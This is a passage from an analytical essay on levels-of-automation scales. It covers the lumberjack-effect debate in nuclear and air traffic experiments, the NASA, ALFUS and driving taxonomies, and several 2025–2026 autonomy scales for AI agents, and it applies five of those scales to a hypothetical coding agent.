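Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a stuck valve while the procedure system kept working, and that a more automated aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They would have tested what happened when the aid disappeared or recommended a wrong step. Endsley, who largely sided with them when entering the dispute in 2024, disagreed on this point because many real automation failures begin with a fault in the equipment that the automation relies on. The stuck valve also left the procedure system unable to continue, so the operators did lose its help. The experiment is a fair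 test of that kind of failure, but it provides little evidence about how people perform when an aid confidently recommends a wrong step.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the first half of the claim. An earlier simulator experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed did measure it. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, but awareness, workload and performance during failures showed no effect. The reported statistics imply that the experiment had only six participants, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators.

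The awareness measure drew the most criticism. An operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, and Wickens and colleagues argued that knowing whether it is open matters when something fails. Endsley added that operators gave their ratings at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve had occupied the crews throughout, so nobody had to recall an isolated event. They also said that no awareness measure has been well validated for this kind of work.

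The objection still seems right. The ratings could have improved while the operators' moment-to-moment knowledge got worse, so the result doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning noted that the meta-analysis has a similar weakness. It counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, which makes it circular to explain those mistakes by lost awareness.

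Endsley also argued that people lose track mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that these crews had only a checklist to follow. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had to diagnose several developing problems in parallel. Endsley further doubted that a stuck valve could surprise anyone by the fourth scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning had assigned the versions in random order and found that crews still differed widely in whether and when they discovered the solution. Random order keeps practice from always favoring the same version, but it doesn't make the fourth stuck valve as unexpected as the first.

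In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their first reply to the criticism, Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. By 2024 the two sides also disagreed about what the lumberjack effect claims. Endsley argues that automation makes people more likely to lose track of what is happening, and that the size of the risk depends on competing tasks, training and how clearly the display shows what the machine is doing. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the effect as a universal prediction and say its defenders should either demonstrate it in realistic work or revise it. Endsley's version is more plausible, but a designer who adopts it needs to know much more about a system than its degree of automation.

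Endsley also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that people had lost track of events in 58 per cent of them. These cases show that professionals can lose track too, but not that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because that would require knowing how many flights went well at each degree.

### What eight crews can and cannot show

An experiment with few crews can easily miss a real delay, so the lack of a significant difference in response time does not prove that automation made no difference. Suppose that high automation delays crews by 20 seconds on average, and that the delay varies among crews with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 40 seconds. An experiment that compares two versions of the system with eight crews would find a significant difference only about 23 per cent of the time. With 34 crews, the chance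 would rise to 80 per cent.

If the eight crews were 20 seconds slower on average, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 13 seconds faster to 53 seconds slower. That result would be compatible with no effect, but also with a delay of nearly a minute while a plant loses coolant.

Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their tests of response time and task performance may have been weak. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94 per cent. The result makes a large effect less likely, but power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, and a smaller effect could still matter in an emergency. If the extra data came from the same eight crews, they are better evidence about those crews than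 about operators in general.

Small samples also weaken the case for the lumberjack effect. One of the drone experiments had six participants, and the other had three for each version. Endsley noted that both showed trends in the predicted direction, with p-values of 0.16 and 0.07. The meta-analysis scored such differences as ties, so it may have understated real effects. But chance often produces nonsignificant trends in samples this small, so they shouldn't count as support for either side.

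### Experiments since 2025

The lumberjack effect is now widely cited. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) presents it as an established consequence of raising the level of automation. Newer experiments support part of it.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 undergraduates look for conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by changing an aircraft's altitude. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students with the more automated version took longer to resolve those six.

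This experiment had 102 people in each group, so it provides much stronger evidence than most of the earlier ones. It also compares automated analysis with automated action, and the 2014 meta-analysis had found the danger in the move from one to the other. But the participants were again students, and the software missed one conflict in five, which makes it far less reliable than controllers would normally accept. People may respond differently to a failure they meet once in several years.

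Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. With both versions of the software, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported more fatigue or a higher workload than usual. The degree of automation was only one of several things that predicted performance, and the other predictors were not very stable either. When students trusted the software more than usual, they resolved more of the conflicts it had missed, but in the team's previous study rising trust had slowed people down.

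Results on workload give less support to the lumberjack effect. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) tested novice students on two versions of an emergency procedure. In one, the automation acted when the student told it to. In the other, it proceeded by itself except for critical decisions. Students rated their overall workload at 25 out of 100 with the more automated version and 22 with the other. The difference was not significant, although the more automated version should have felt easier. Students also felt significantly more rushed with it, but they reacted faster to a second task, which suggests that they had some spare attention. Software that sets its own pace may reduce the amount people have to do while also limiting the time they have to do it.

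Workload may also fall in a jump rather than gradually as automation increases. Wickens has suggested that responses to automation sometimes change this way. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, an experiment from January 2026, people rated their workload much lower when the robots were fully automated, but their ratings did not differ significantly between the two lower levels.

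Drivers can behave quite differently at the same level of automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies of supervised driving disagree about workload, with some finding it much the same as in manual driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers' awareness deteriorated with either system when they turned to other tasks, and that highly automated driving gave them more opportunity to do so. If that is how automation affects awareness, a car's level predicts how free drivers are to do other tasks, but their awareness depends on whether they do them.

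### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would need professionals doing their own jobs and facing the kinds of failures that occur in them. Halden, the Norwegian research programme behind the nuclear experiments, has started work on such failures. Skraaning (2024) lists failures in which automation hides a fault in the plant, or two automatic systems work against each other, and describes a small simulator for studying how individual operators cope with them. A good test would include these as well as the plain breakdowns and wrong advice that Wickens and colleagues wanted.

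A study of whether failures are harder to handle at a higher degree of automation would have to include failures at every degree it compares. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, an air traffic simulation from May 2026, had one phase with high automation, one with low automation and one with high automation that malfunctioned. It had no low-automation phase with a malfunction, so its design can show that failures are hard to handle, but not whether they are harder to handle with more automation.

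Studies of how controllers respond to a surprise failure need many participants, because each person can meet a first failure only once and so can test only one version of the system. If individual recovery times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, researchers need about 64 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-second delay, or 256 professionals for four versions. They would need about 125 people per version to estimate the difference between two versions to within 10 seconds either way, which a convincing finding of "no real effect" might require. No single control room has that many operators, so several training centres would have to run the same scenarios and pool the results.

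Before seeing any data, both sides would have to agree on how to rank the versions, how long a delay must be to matter, and how to measure awareness during events, for example by asking whether a particular valve is open. Also beforehand, defenders of the lumberjack effect would have to predict how much slower recovery will be at each step and whether the largest increase will come between analysis and choice, and critics would have to state what result would change their minds.

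The researchers should then use the results to predict how people would perform with an untested system in a different industry. One team would know only the system's degree of automation, and another would also know about its display, its reliability and the operators' other tasks. If the first team did no better than guessing from the average of all the earlier systems, designers would have little reason to consult the degree of automation alone.

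## Whether more dimensions remove the overlaps and gaps

Engineers can record several numbers if a single one leaves out too much. Andrew Williams surveyed autonomy scales in his chapter of Williams and Scharre's NATO volume and sorted them into three kinds. Linear scales, such as Sheridan and Verplank's list, have one row of levels. Multi-dimensional scales, such as the four-stage model, give each function its own level. Contextual scales also take into account conditions outside the machine, such as the terrain it has to cross.

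Williams thinks linear scales are easy for policymakers to understand and write into rules, but too ambiguous for engineering. He reproduces a scale by the US Air Force researcher Bruce Clough that runs from 0 for a remotely piloted drone to 10 for a fully autonomous one. At Level 4 a drone adapts to faults and events, and at Levels 5 and 6 it coordinates and cooperates with other drones. A drone that mapped Arctic ice alone for a month, working around its own faults, would have no other drones to cooperate with. It would apparently stay at Level 4, below a drone that copes less well alone but can fly in formation. Clough's scale combines how well a drone copes alone with how well it works with others, and a second dimension would allow a separate rating for each.

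### Eight levels for each of four functions

In 2003 a NASA team was developing flight-management software for a new crewed spacecraft and had to decide how autonomous to make it. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski report in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* that the tests they found in the literature measured finished systems and so were no help at the design stage. They divided the software's work into four functions, using terms from the American military theorist John Boyd: observe (gather and filter data), orient (analyse the data and work out options), decide (rank the options) and act (carry one out). Each function has eight levels, given here in shortened form.

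| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Computer sorts the data, shows nothing | Computer interprets, shows nothing | Computer ranks options, shows nothing | Computer acts, person cannot interact |
| 7 | Shows only that it is running | Shows results only in set circumstances | Shows a short list without reasons | Acts, reports only if circumstances require, allows override afterwards |
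| 6 | Shows filtered data by priority | Interprets, shows all results | Shows a short list with reasons | Acts, reports, allows override afterwards |
| 5 | Shows filtered data, not prioritised | Interprets, person is backup | Ranks options, shows all results with reasons | Allows a veto, for a time that depends on the situation |
| 4 | Shows all data, highlights what is relevant | Predicts, person interprets | Both rank, computer's ranking comes first | Allows a veto, for a fixed time |
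| 3 | Shows all data, unsorted | Predicts with person as backup, person interprets | Both rank, person's ranking comes first | Acts once the person approves |
| 2 | Person gathers, computer is backup | Person analyses, computer is backup | Person ranks, computer is a tool | Person acts, computer is backup |
| 1 | Person alone | Person alone | Person alone | Person alone |

If an engine fails during launch, the software shows the crew the important readings in order of priority (Observe 6) and interprets them with the crew as backup (Orient 5). It then ranks every possible landing site, gives its reasons (Decide 5), and changes course only if the crew approves (Act 3). On the 1992 version of Sheridan's list, this software fits Level 2 because it offers a full set of options, and Level 5 because it waits for approval. The profile (6, 5, 5, 3) removes this overlap by recording the options under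 Decide and the approval under Act. Profiles generally remove overlaps that arise because different levels describe different functions.

The NASA team wrote a questionnaire for choosing a level. The version for deciding has 35 questions, such as how well a person can understand what the software does and how many lines of code it will need. The answers produce two scores: the highest level that people would trust, and the highest level whose benefits justify its cost. Designers use the lower of the two, or try to raise it, for example by training the crew. An early version merged all the answers into one score, which Proud and colleagues came to see as a major flaw, because low cost doesn't help if the crew won't trust the software.

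In the first results, functions used during ascent tended to score highest, since a person has little time to respond during ascent, and deciding scored lowest. But the team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire, so a score of 5 did not necessarily mean Level 5 in the table. The scores could only suggest that one function should have a higher level than another.

### Why most profiles cannot be ranked

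A scale with *l* levels on each of *d* dimensions has *l* to the power *d* possible profiles. The NASA scale has eight levels on each of four dimensions, so it has 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096. Williams gives a different formula, the number of ways to choose *d* items from *l* × *d*. Read literally, this formula gives 35,960 for the NASA scale, because it also counts selections with two levels on one dimension and none on another.

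Some profiles are higher than others. A system at (6, 5, 5, 3) is more automated than one at (4, 5, 3, 3), because it is at least as high on every function and higher on two. If each of two systems is higher than the other on some function, the levels alone don't determine which is more automated. This happens more often as dimensions are added. For two profiles picked at random, with eight levels for each function, the chance that they can be ranked or are identical is 62 per cent with two functions and 20 per cent with four. Real systems are not random, so their figures would differ, but a designer comparing two proposals should expect to meet the problem.

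The usual way to rank systems that have a separate level for each function is to average the levels. If system A has levels 8 and 2 on two functions and system B has levels 4 and 5, equal weights rank A higher, but weights of 0.3 and 0.7 rank B higher. The order changes when the weight on the first function falls below three sevenths, and the scale does not determine what that weight should be.

Agreeing on weights would not be enough, because the levels are ordinal and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Suppose an engineer renumbers only Levels 5, 6 and 7, as 7, 7.3 and 7.6. The order of the levels is unchanged, but B moves from (4, 5) to (4, 7) while A stays at (8, 2), so B now has the higher total even with equal weights.

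| How the engineer averages | A | B | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.0 | 4.5 | A |
| Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | B |
| Equal weights, levels renamed | 5.0 | 5.5 | B |

Neither system has changed, so the average partly measures the engineer's choice of labels. The NASA team tried to make the steps between levels roughly consistent across the four columns but offered no unit for checking this. They also warned that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs or training requirements as a 5 for orienting.

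Taking the lowest level instead of the average is safer in one respect, because the ranking doesn't depend on how the engineer spaces the labels. A's lowest level is 2 and B's is 4, so B stays ahead. But this method still assumes that a 4 on one function can be compared with a 2 on another, and it ignores everything except each system's lowest level.

### Scoring the mission and the surroundings

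Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) argue in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* that independence from people means little unless the job and its surroundings are also considered. Their example is a washing machine, which needs no human help during a cycle, though few people would call it highly autonomous. The framework, which came out of workshops sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence.

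An evaluator divides a mission into tasks, and those into smaller tasks, until each is simple enough to score. In a mission to scout a route, one of the smallest tasks is moving to a position at a safe distance. The evaluator scores each of the smallest tasks on several measures for each axis and takes a weighted average of the scores. The evaluator then averages these results to score the larger tasks, and so on up to the whole mission.

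In the worked example, the small task scores 6 on one measure, weighted 1, and 8 on another, weighted 1.2. Huang and colleagues calculate (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. The weighted total should be divided by the sum of the weights, 2.2, which gives about 7.1. With their method, a task that scored 10 on both measures would get 11, above the top of a ten-point scale. Correcting the divisor would fix this, but it would not make the steps between scores equal. Averaging can also hide a weakness. Huang and colleagues point out that a vehicle with poor perception may be unable to use its advanced tactics, in which case the lower of the two scores is the better guide.

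The workshop had to revise the environmental axis early on. The basic measure divided the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the result is 1, which represents the simplest possible environment. If no move is acceptable, the result is infinite. But a railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through. The group therefore added a second measure for the difficulty of carrying out a move, with five grades from unrestricted to physically impossible.

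Difficulty also depends on the vehicle. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that would stop a small one, but it can't cross a narrow bridge that the small one can. The ditch and the bridge therefore can't be ranked in the same order of difficulty for both vehicles, so the environmental axis partly measures the vehicle.

The axes also overlap. When a robot searches a collapsed building, the rubble is part of its surroundings and also makes the mission complex, so an evaluator could count it on either axis or both. The group considered merging the two axes and decided against it, but left open where to draw the line between them.

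The group was wary of combining the three axes into one number, which it called "probably an over-simplified" way to convey what a machine can do. Huang and colleagues list three designs that score (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence, each totaling 15. The second does simple jobs almost without help, and the third does complex jobs in easy surroundings. A buyer who needed one of these two would probably have little use for the other.

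Some differences in context can't be ranked. In a presentation to governments discussing autonomous weapons, the American think tank CNAS (2015) distinguished a machine's relationship with its human operator, its intelligence, and the task it performs. It considered the task the most important. A toaster and a landmine are both very simple automatic devices, so they could have the same profile on any scale that counts only human involvement and intelligence. Adding the task distinguishes them but doesn't put one at a higher level than the other, because making toast and exploding differ in kind.

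### Where one function ends and another begins

Profiles also depend on how the work is divided into functions, as Williams notes. For example, software might work out three possible routes and leave the choice to a person. The NASA scale places working out options under orienting, while Ruscio and colleagues place it under decision selection in the GALA framework from Airbus. The same software would therefore raise the level of a different function on each scale, although both scales have four functions and derive from much the same research.

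Gaps and overlaps can also persist within a single function. The NASA levels for deciding cover software that shows all its results with reasons (Level 5), a short list with reasons (Level 6) and a short list without reasons (Level 7). Software that ranks the options and shows all of them without reasons fits none of these levels. The levels for acting overlap in the same way as the later levels of Sheridan's list. Software that gives the crew thirty seconds to veto a course correction, then reports the correction and lets them reverse it, fits both Level 4 and Level 6. The NASA scheme has a separate scale for each of the four functions, but the scale for acting still combines permission and reporting.

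GALA's levels run from no support (0) to fully automated (5), and each number has the same general meaning for every function, which makes the scale easier to learn. For acting, the operator can watch and interrupt the action at Level 4 and can do neither at Level 5. A drone whose operator can watch it release a parcel but can't stop it fits neither level. Inagaki's Level 6.5 filled a similar gap in the older list.

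People and machines can also share a function. On the NASA scale, both may rank the options when deciding, and the level depends on whose ranking takes priority. This works well for ordinary disagreements, but it does not cover a rule that the spacecraft may change course only if the crew and the computer independently choose the same landing site, because then neither ranking takes priority.

A function may also pass between the person and the machine during the work. Ruscio and colleagues describe a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order. In normal traffic they rate it 3 for acquiring information, 5 for analysing it, 2 for deciding and 0 for acting, since the controller gives the pilots their instructions. In heavier traffic an improved version might rise to 3 for deciding and 4 for acting, sending arrival times to the aircraft while the controller watches.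 The tool then needs two profiles and a rule for switching between them. The controller mainly needs to know which profile currently applies, which a list of levels cannot show.

Ruscio and colleagues want GALA to support such changes, but in 2024 they still had to validate it and were planning another version for dividing tasks during operation. The ALFUS working group had met the same difficulty years earlier. It distinguished a vehicle's nominal level from its level at a given instant but did not settle how the two are related.

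### Grids and codes

In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), who work on law and public governance, propose a scheme for people without technical training. It plots automation against technical autonomy, with five levels of each. Automation is about who does what, from a machine that only offers suggestions to one that acts without telling anyone. Technical autonomy is about how independently the machine works. Two driverless cars can both have the highest level of automation even if one follows fixed rules while the other learns from experience and exchanges data with other machines. A scale of who does what misses this difference, which matters when someone has to answer for an accident, because the second car's actions are harder to predict and explain afterwards.

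The levels of technical autonomy are less successful. They come from four yes-or-no questions: whether people can trace how the machine reaches its output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the machine learns, and whether it can draw on new sources of data. The answers can combine in 16 ways, but the scheme has only five levels. Each level keeps the features of the one below and adds another, so a machine that has a higher level's feature but lacks a lower one's fits no level.

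In a prize draw run by a published program, for example, anyone can follow each step, but the winner changes every time. The draw fits neither Level 1, which covers visible steps only if the output is fixed, nor Level 3, which covers varying output only if the steps are hidden. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that yes-or-no answers simplify matters, and say that the choice of dimensions and levels depends on what a taxonomy is for. Recording the four answers separately would cover all sixteen cases, but would lose the simple grid that made the scheme attractive.

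For vehicles, *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) keeps the SAE level, adds the operating conditions and a nine-point readiness scale, and combines them in a short code. In plain words, its entries for two systems then on the road are as follows.

| | Waymo robotaxi | Mercedes highway pilot |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | 3 |
| Country | United States | Germany and United States |
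| Roads | Highways and city streets | Highways without construction sites |
| Light and weather | Day and night, dry or wet | Daylight, dry |
| Speed | Below 60 km/h | Below 60 km/h |
| Other limits | San Francisco only | Needs a vehicle ahead, no glare |
| Readiness | 9 | 9 |

The readiness scale separates the prototype robotaxi from the finished car, both of which J3016 puts at the same level. A vehicle on trial with a safety driver is at readiness 6 or 7, and one in commercial use without a safety driver is at 9.

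The code has fewer gaps than a fixed list because its line for other limits can hold anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. But two people may describe the same limit in different words, or put it on different lines. The fixed categories also have gaps. Betz and colleagues mention that regulators might one day approve a car for light rain but not heavy rain, whereas the code has only "dry" and "wet". They also expect experts to disagree about how to classify some systems.

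The entries also depend on one another. Betz and colleagues concluded that restricting a Level 4 system to the highway itself makes no sense, because the system has to be able to take a sleeping passenger to a safe parking place. J3016, however, allows a Level 4 car to stop in its lane in some circumstances. Whether a system can be both Level 4 and restricted to the highway therefore depends on how safe the stop has to be, which the code doesn't record.

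Diggers, lorries and farm machines often work in groups, and driving is only part of what they do. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) therefore classifies vehicles by how they work together as well as by how much people do. Cooperative vehicles help each other but have separate goals, like cars negotiating who crosses a narrow bridge first. Collaborative vehicles share a goal, like a digger and a lorry moving a heap of gravel. With its subdivisions, the scheme has nine classes of interaction and four of automation, or 36 combinations.

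Warg and colleagues acknowledge that a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together, can fit either type. It is collaborative if one company sends all the lorries to the same depot, and cooperative if strangers join up for a stretch of motorway. The same lorries with the same software could therefore change class at a junction. That may be reasonable for a classification of goals, but a buyer can't determine the class by examining the vehicle.

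The other dimension has a more serious gap. It distinguishes supervised automation, in which a person monitors the machine and intervenes, from unsupervised automation, in which no human intervention is necessary. The user of a Level 3 car doesn't have to monitor the driving but does have to take over on request, so the car fits neither category. Warg and colleagues added a useful second dimension but simplified this one so much that it leaves out a case J3016 already covered.

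### Measuring what the machine does

Most of these disputes are about descriptions, so watching the machine and counting how often people step in might avoid them. ALFUS includes such a measure, the share of a mission during which operators interact with the vehicle. In its table of reference levels, 6 to 35 per cent corresponds to Level 7, 36 to 65 per cent to Level 4, and 66 to 95 per cent to Level 1.

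In a two-hour mission, an operator might steer or give instructions for 30 minutes and watch the screen for another hour. If only the 30 minutes count as interaction, the share is 25 per cent, which points to Level 7. If watching counts too, it is 75 per cent, which points to Level 1. The share can be measured exactly only after someone decides which activities count. Huang and colleagues suggest that interaction time might include monitoring, but they had not settled how to break it down.

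Counting events raises a similar problem, because the result depends on how the observer groups them. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, summarises a measure by Meakin that compares the number of changes in a machine's environment with the number of times a supervisor interacts with the machine. If there are 50 changes and 5 interactions, the machine handled 45 of the 50 changes and scores 90 per cent. If another observer groups the same changes into 10 larger ones, the machine handled 5 of the 10 and scores 50 per cent.

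Pittman objects that existing measures need inside information, such as the machine's goals, which an observer of an unknown machine doesn't have. He proposes recording the machine's actions as a sequence and comparing it with what a person would do. The comparison uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If a person would slow down, turn left and speed up, and the car also stops before turning, the distance is 1.

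No experiment has tested the proposal yet. It needs a table of human behaviour for each kind of action, and a table for a car's turns would not work for a drone's. It can also suggest only a minimum level, because a machine may be capable of more than it has shown. Read literally, the formula also assigns higher levels to larger distances from human behaviour, so a car that drove exactly like a person would score 0 and be placed at Level 1, while an erratic car could reach Level 5.

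Even a better formula could use only what an observer can see. A car steered by software and a car steered by a skilled remote driver may make the same turns. A machine whose operator approves every proposal within a second leaves almost the same record as a machine that needs no approval, although the operator could have refused. Behaviour is therefore a better measure of self-sufficiency than of the permissions and duties that most levels describe.

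## Whether the new scales for AI agents avoid the old faults

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers and companies wrote at least ten scales of autonomy for agents in 2025 and 2026, and several borrowed from J3016 or Sheridan and Verplank. If the old faults came from inexperience, the new scales should have fewer of them.

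AI companies define even the word "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently, whereas Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that works through forty fixed steps without help could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

### Five roles for the user

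*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by the user's role. Its running example is an agent that researches the use of generative AI in the United States and writes a report.

| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises articles on request |
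| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and share out the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views, and the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

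Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A company could build the research agent at any of the five levels with the same model, tools and surroundings, by changing when it stops and what the user can do. An agent that can only use a calculator might run unsupervised all day, while a far more capable one consults its user before every step. This improves on scales that assume a machine gains freedom as it gains ability, and is close to the distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency.

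Their proposed test partly undoes this separation, because it measures how much help an agent needs, while the definitions of the levels concern how much involvement the design allows. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as Level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and an unreliable agent with nothing but an off switch succeeds on 60 per cent of the tasks. It is Level 5 by definition, because its user can only observe. But it fails the test for Level 5, and the tester can't offer more help because the agent has no way to receive any.

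Feng and colleagues also want outside bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The company would have to renew the certificate if the tools or the environment changed. A user who connects an agent to a new database changes both, so on a strict reading the certificate could lapse while the agent is in use.

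### Other scales from the AI laboratories

*Levels of AGI*, an earlier framework from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, names its levels after the AI's role. Level 0 has no AI, and at Levels 1 to 5 the AI is a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, respectively. The "consultant" at Level 2 is an AI that helps when asked, whereas the "consultant" at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale is a person whom the AI asks for advice. Morris and colleagues expect more capable AI to make the higher levels possible, though they accept that a lower level may suit some tasks better. Feng and colleagues reply that more capable models make agents more effective at every level.

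In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Google DeepMind's Iason Gabriel profile an agent by rating it from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy levels from J3016.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
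| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The extra dimensions are useful here because AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy level, although AlphaGo can only affect a game. As with other profiles, some pairs of systems can't be ranked overall. For example, the robotaxi is higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

Efficacy depends partly on the kind of environment, and the profile's environment categories leave a gap. In a *simulated* environment, the agent works within controlled boundaries and people can often reset the system. In a *mediated* one, it affects the outside world only through people. In a *physical* one, it handles tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's live customer records fits none of these, because the records are real, nobody has to carry out the deletion for it, and it touches no physical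 object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as acting mainly through a mediated environment but able to affect the world more directly by sending instructions to other software. They present the efficacy ratings as initial guidance and expect others to refine them.

### Scales from 2026

The energy company ExxonMobil separated capability from permission more fully, giving each agent a capability level, C1 to C5, and an allowed level, A1 to A5 (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Separating Capability from Permission*). Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its allowed level. They then lower the allowed level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. An agent that can run a whole workflow may therefore be allowed only to make recommendations.

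Two five-level scales give 25 combinations, but an agent's allowed level can't exceed its capability level, which rules out ten of them. This is sensible as company policy, since the excluded agents would have more freedom than ability, but it leaves a gap in the classification. An email filter that only recognises patterns appears to be C1, so its highest allowed level is A1, at which a person has to start every task. Yet email filters run unattended all day, mostly without trouble. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table doesn't allow for this.

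Other recent scales combine capability and permission again. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies Mirsky's six-level scale to agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer. They reach only Level 2, because Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. Their failure to do this keeps their level low, even though it makes their freedom more dangerous, so a low level on this scale does not imply close supervision.

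*Data Agents* (2026) uses six levels modelled on J3016. Its Level 4 agents need neither supervision nor explicit instructions, and look for problems in a company's data. A reliable agent that works unsupervised but only on request meets part of this definition. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three levels for medical agents. At Level 2 a clinician reviews the agent's output before any clinical action, and at Level 3 the agent runs the whole process from image to follow-up appointment. An agent that books routine scans itself but leaves every diagnosis to a doctor falls between Levels 2 and 3.

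*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases five levels on four dimensions of authority, and presents the dimensions as complete and without redundancy. Five levels are too few to give every combination of the dimensions its own level. Simmler and Frischknecht's scheme had the same problem.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a more modest scheme, called TGP. At A0, an agent may only observe. It can make proposals at A1, act after approval at A2, and act by itself within limits at A3. At A4, it can also pass some of its authority to other agents. The paper states that these levels are specific to TGP.

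### One coding agent on five scales

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move a shop's customer records to a new database and rewrite the software that uses them. The agent edits files freely but asks before deleting data. It runs for four hours and delegates the testing to three other agents.

The agent fits two levels on Feng and colleagues' scale. It is Level 4 by what it requires of its user, since it needs the programmer only to approve deletions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists Devin, another coding agent, at that level. But the files are on the programmer's own computer, so the programmer can also rewrite the agent's code or take over at any moment, which is characteristic of Level 2.

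Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels overlap in a similar way. At Level 3, a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions, such as whether to delete records. At Level 4, it does everything itself in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in others. If "certain circumstances" means any work that deletes nothing, the coding agent fits both levels. Its efficacy level is also unclear, because the database is live.

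Zheng and colleagues list advanced coding agents at C4. The agent's allowed level is harder to assign. A3 covers actions that a person approves or can reverse, which fits both the deletions and the edits, since programmers can normally restore earlier versions. But A3 is also meant for work that someone supervises. If the programmer goes to lunch and returns only for the deletion requests, nobody is watching the individual steps, which is how Zheng and colleagues describe A4.

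| Scale | Result for the coding agent | What causes the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Level 4, expert | It would stay there if it deleted data without asking |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 or Level 2 | What the agent requires and what the user can do point to different levels |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 3 or 4, goal complexity 4, generality 3, no clear efficacy level | Live data is not simulated, mediated or physical |
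| Zheng and colleagues | C4, with A3 or A4 | It asks for approval, but nobody supervises the steps |
| TGP | A2 for deletions, A3 for edits, A4 for delegation | One agent has three kinds of authority |

The *Levels of AGI* scale gives a single answer only because it leaves out the approval, which may be what the shop's owner cares about most. TGP's three answers are more useful, as long as nobody reduces them to the highest one. None of the five results would change if the agent ran for four minutes instead of four hours with the same permissions and supervision.

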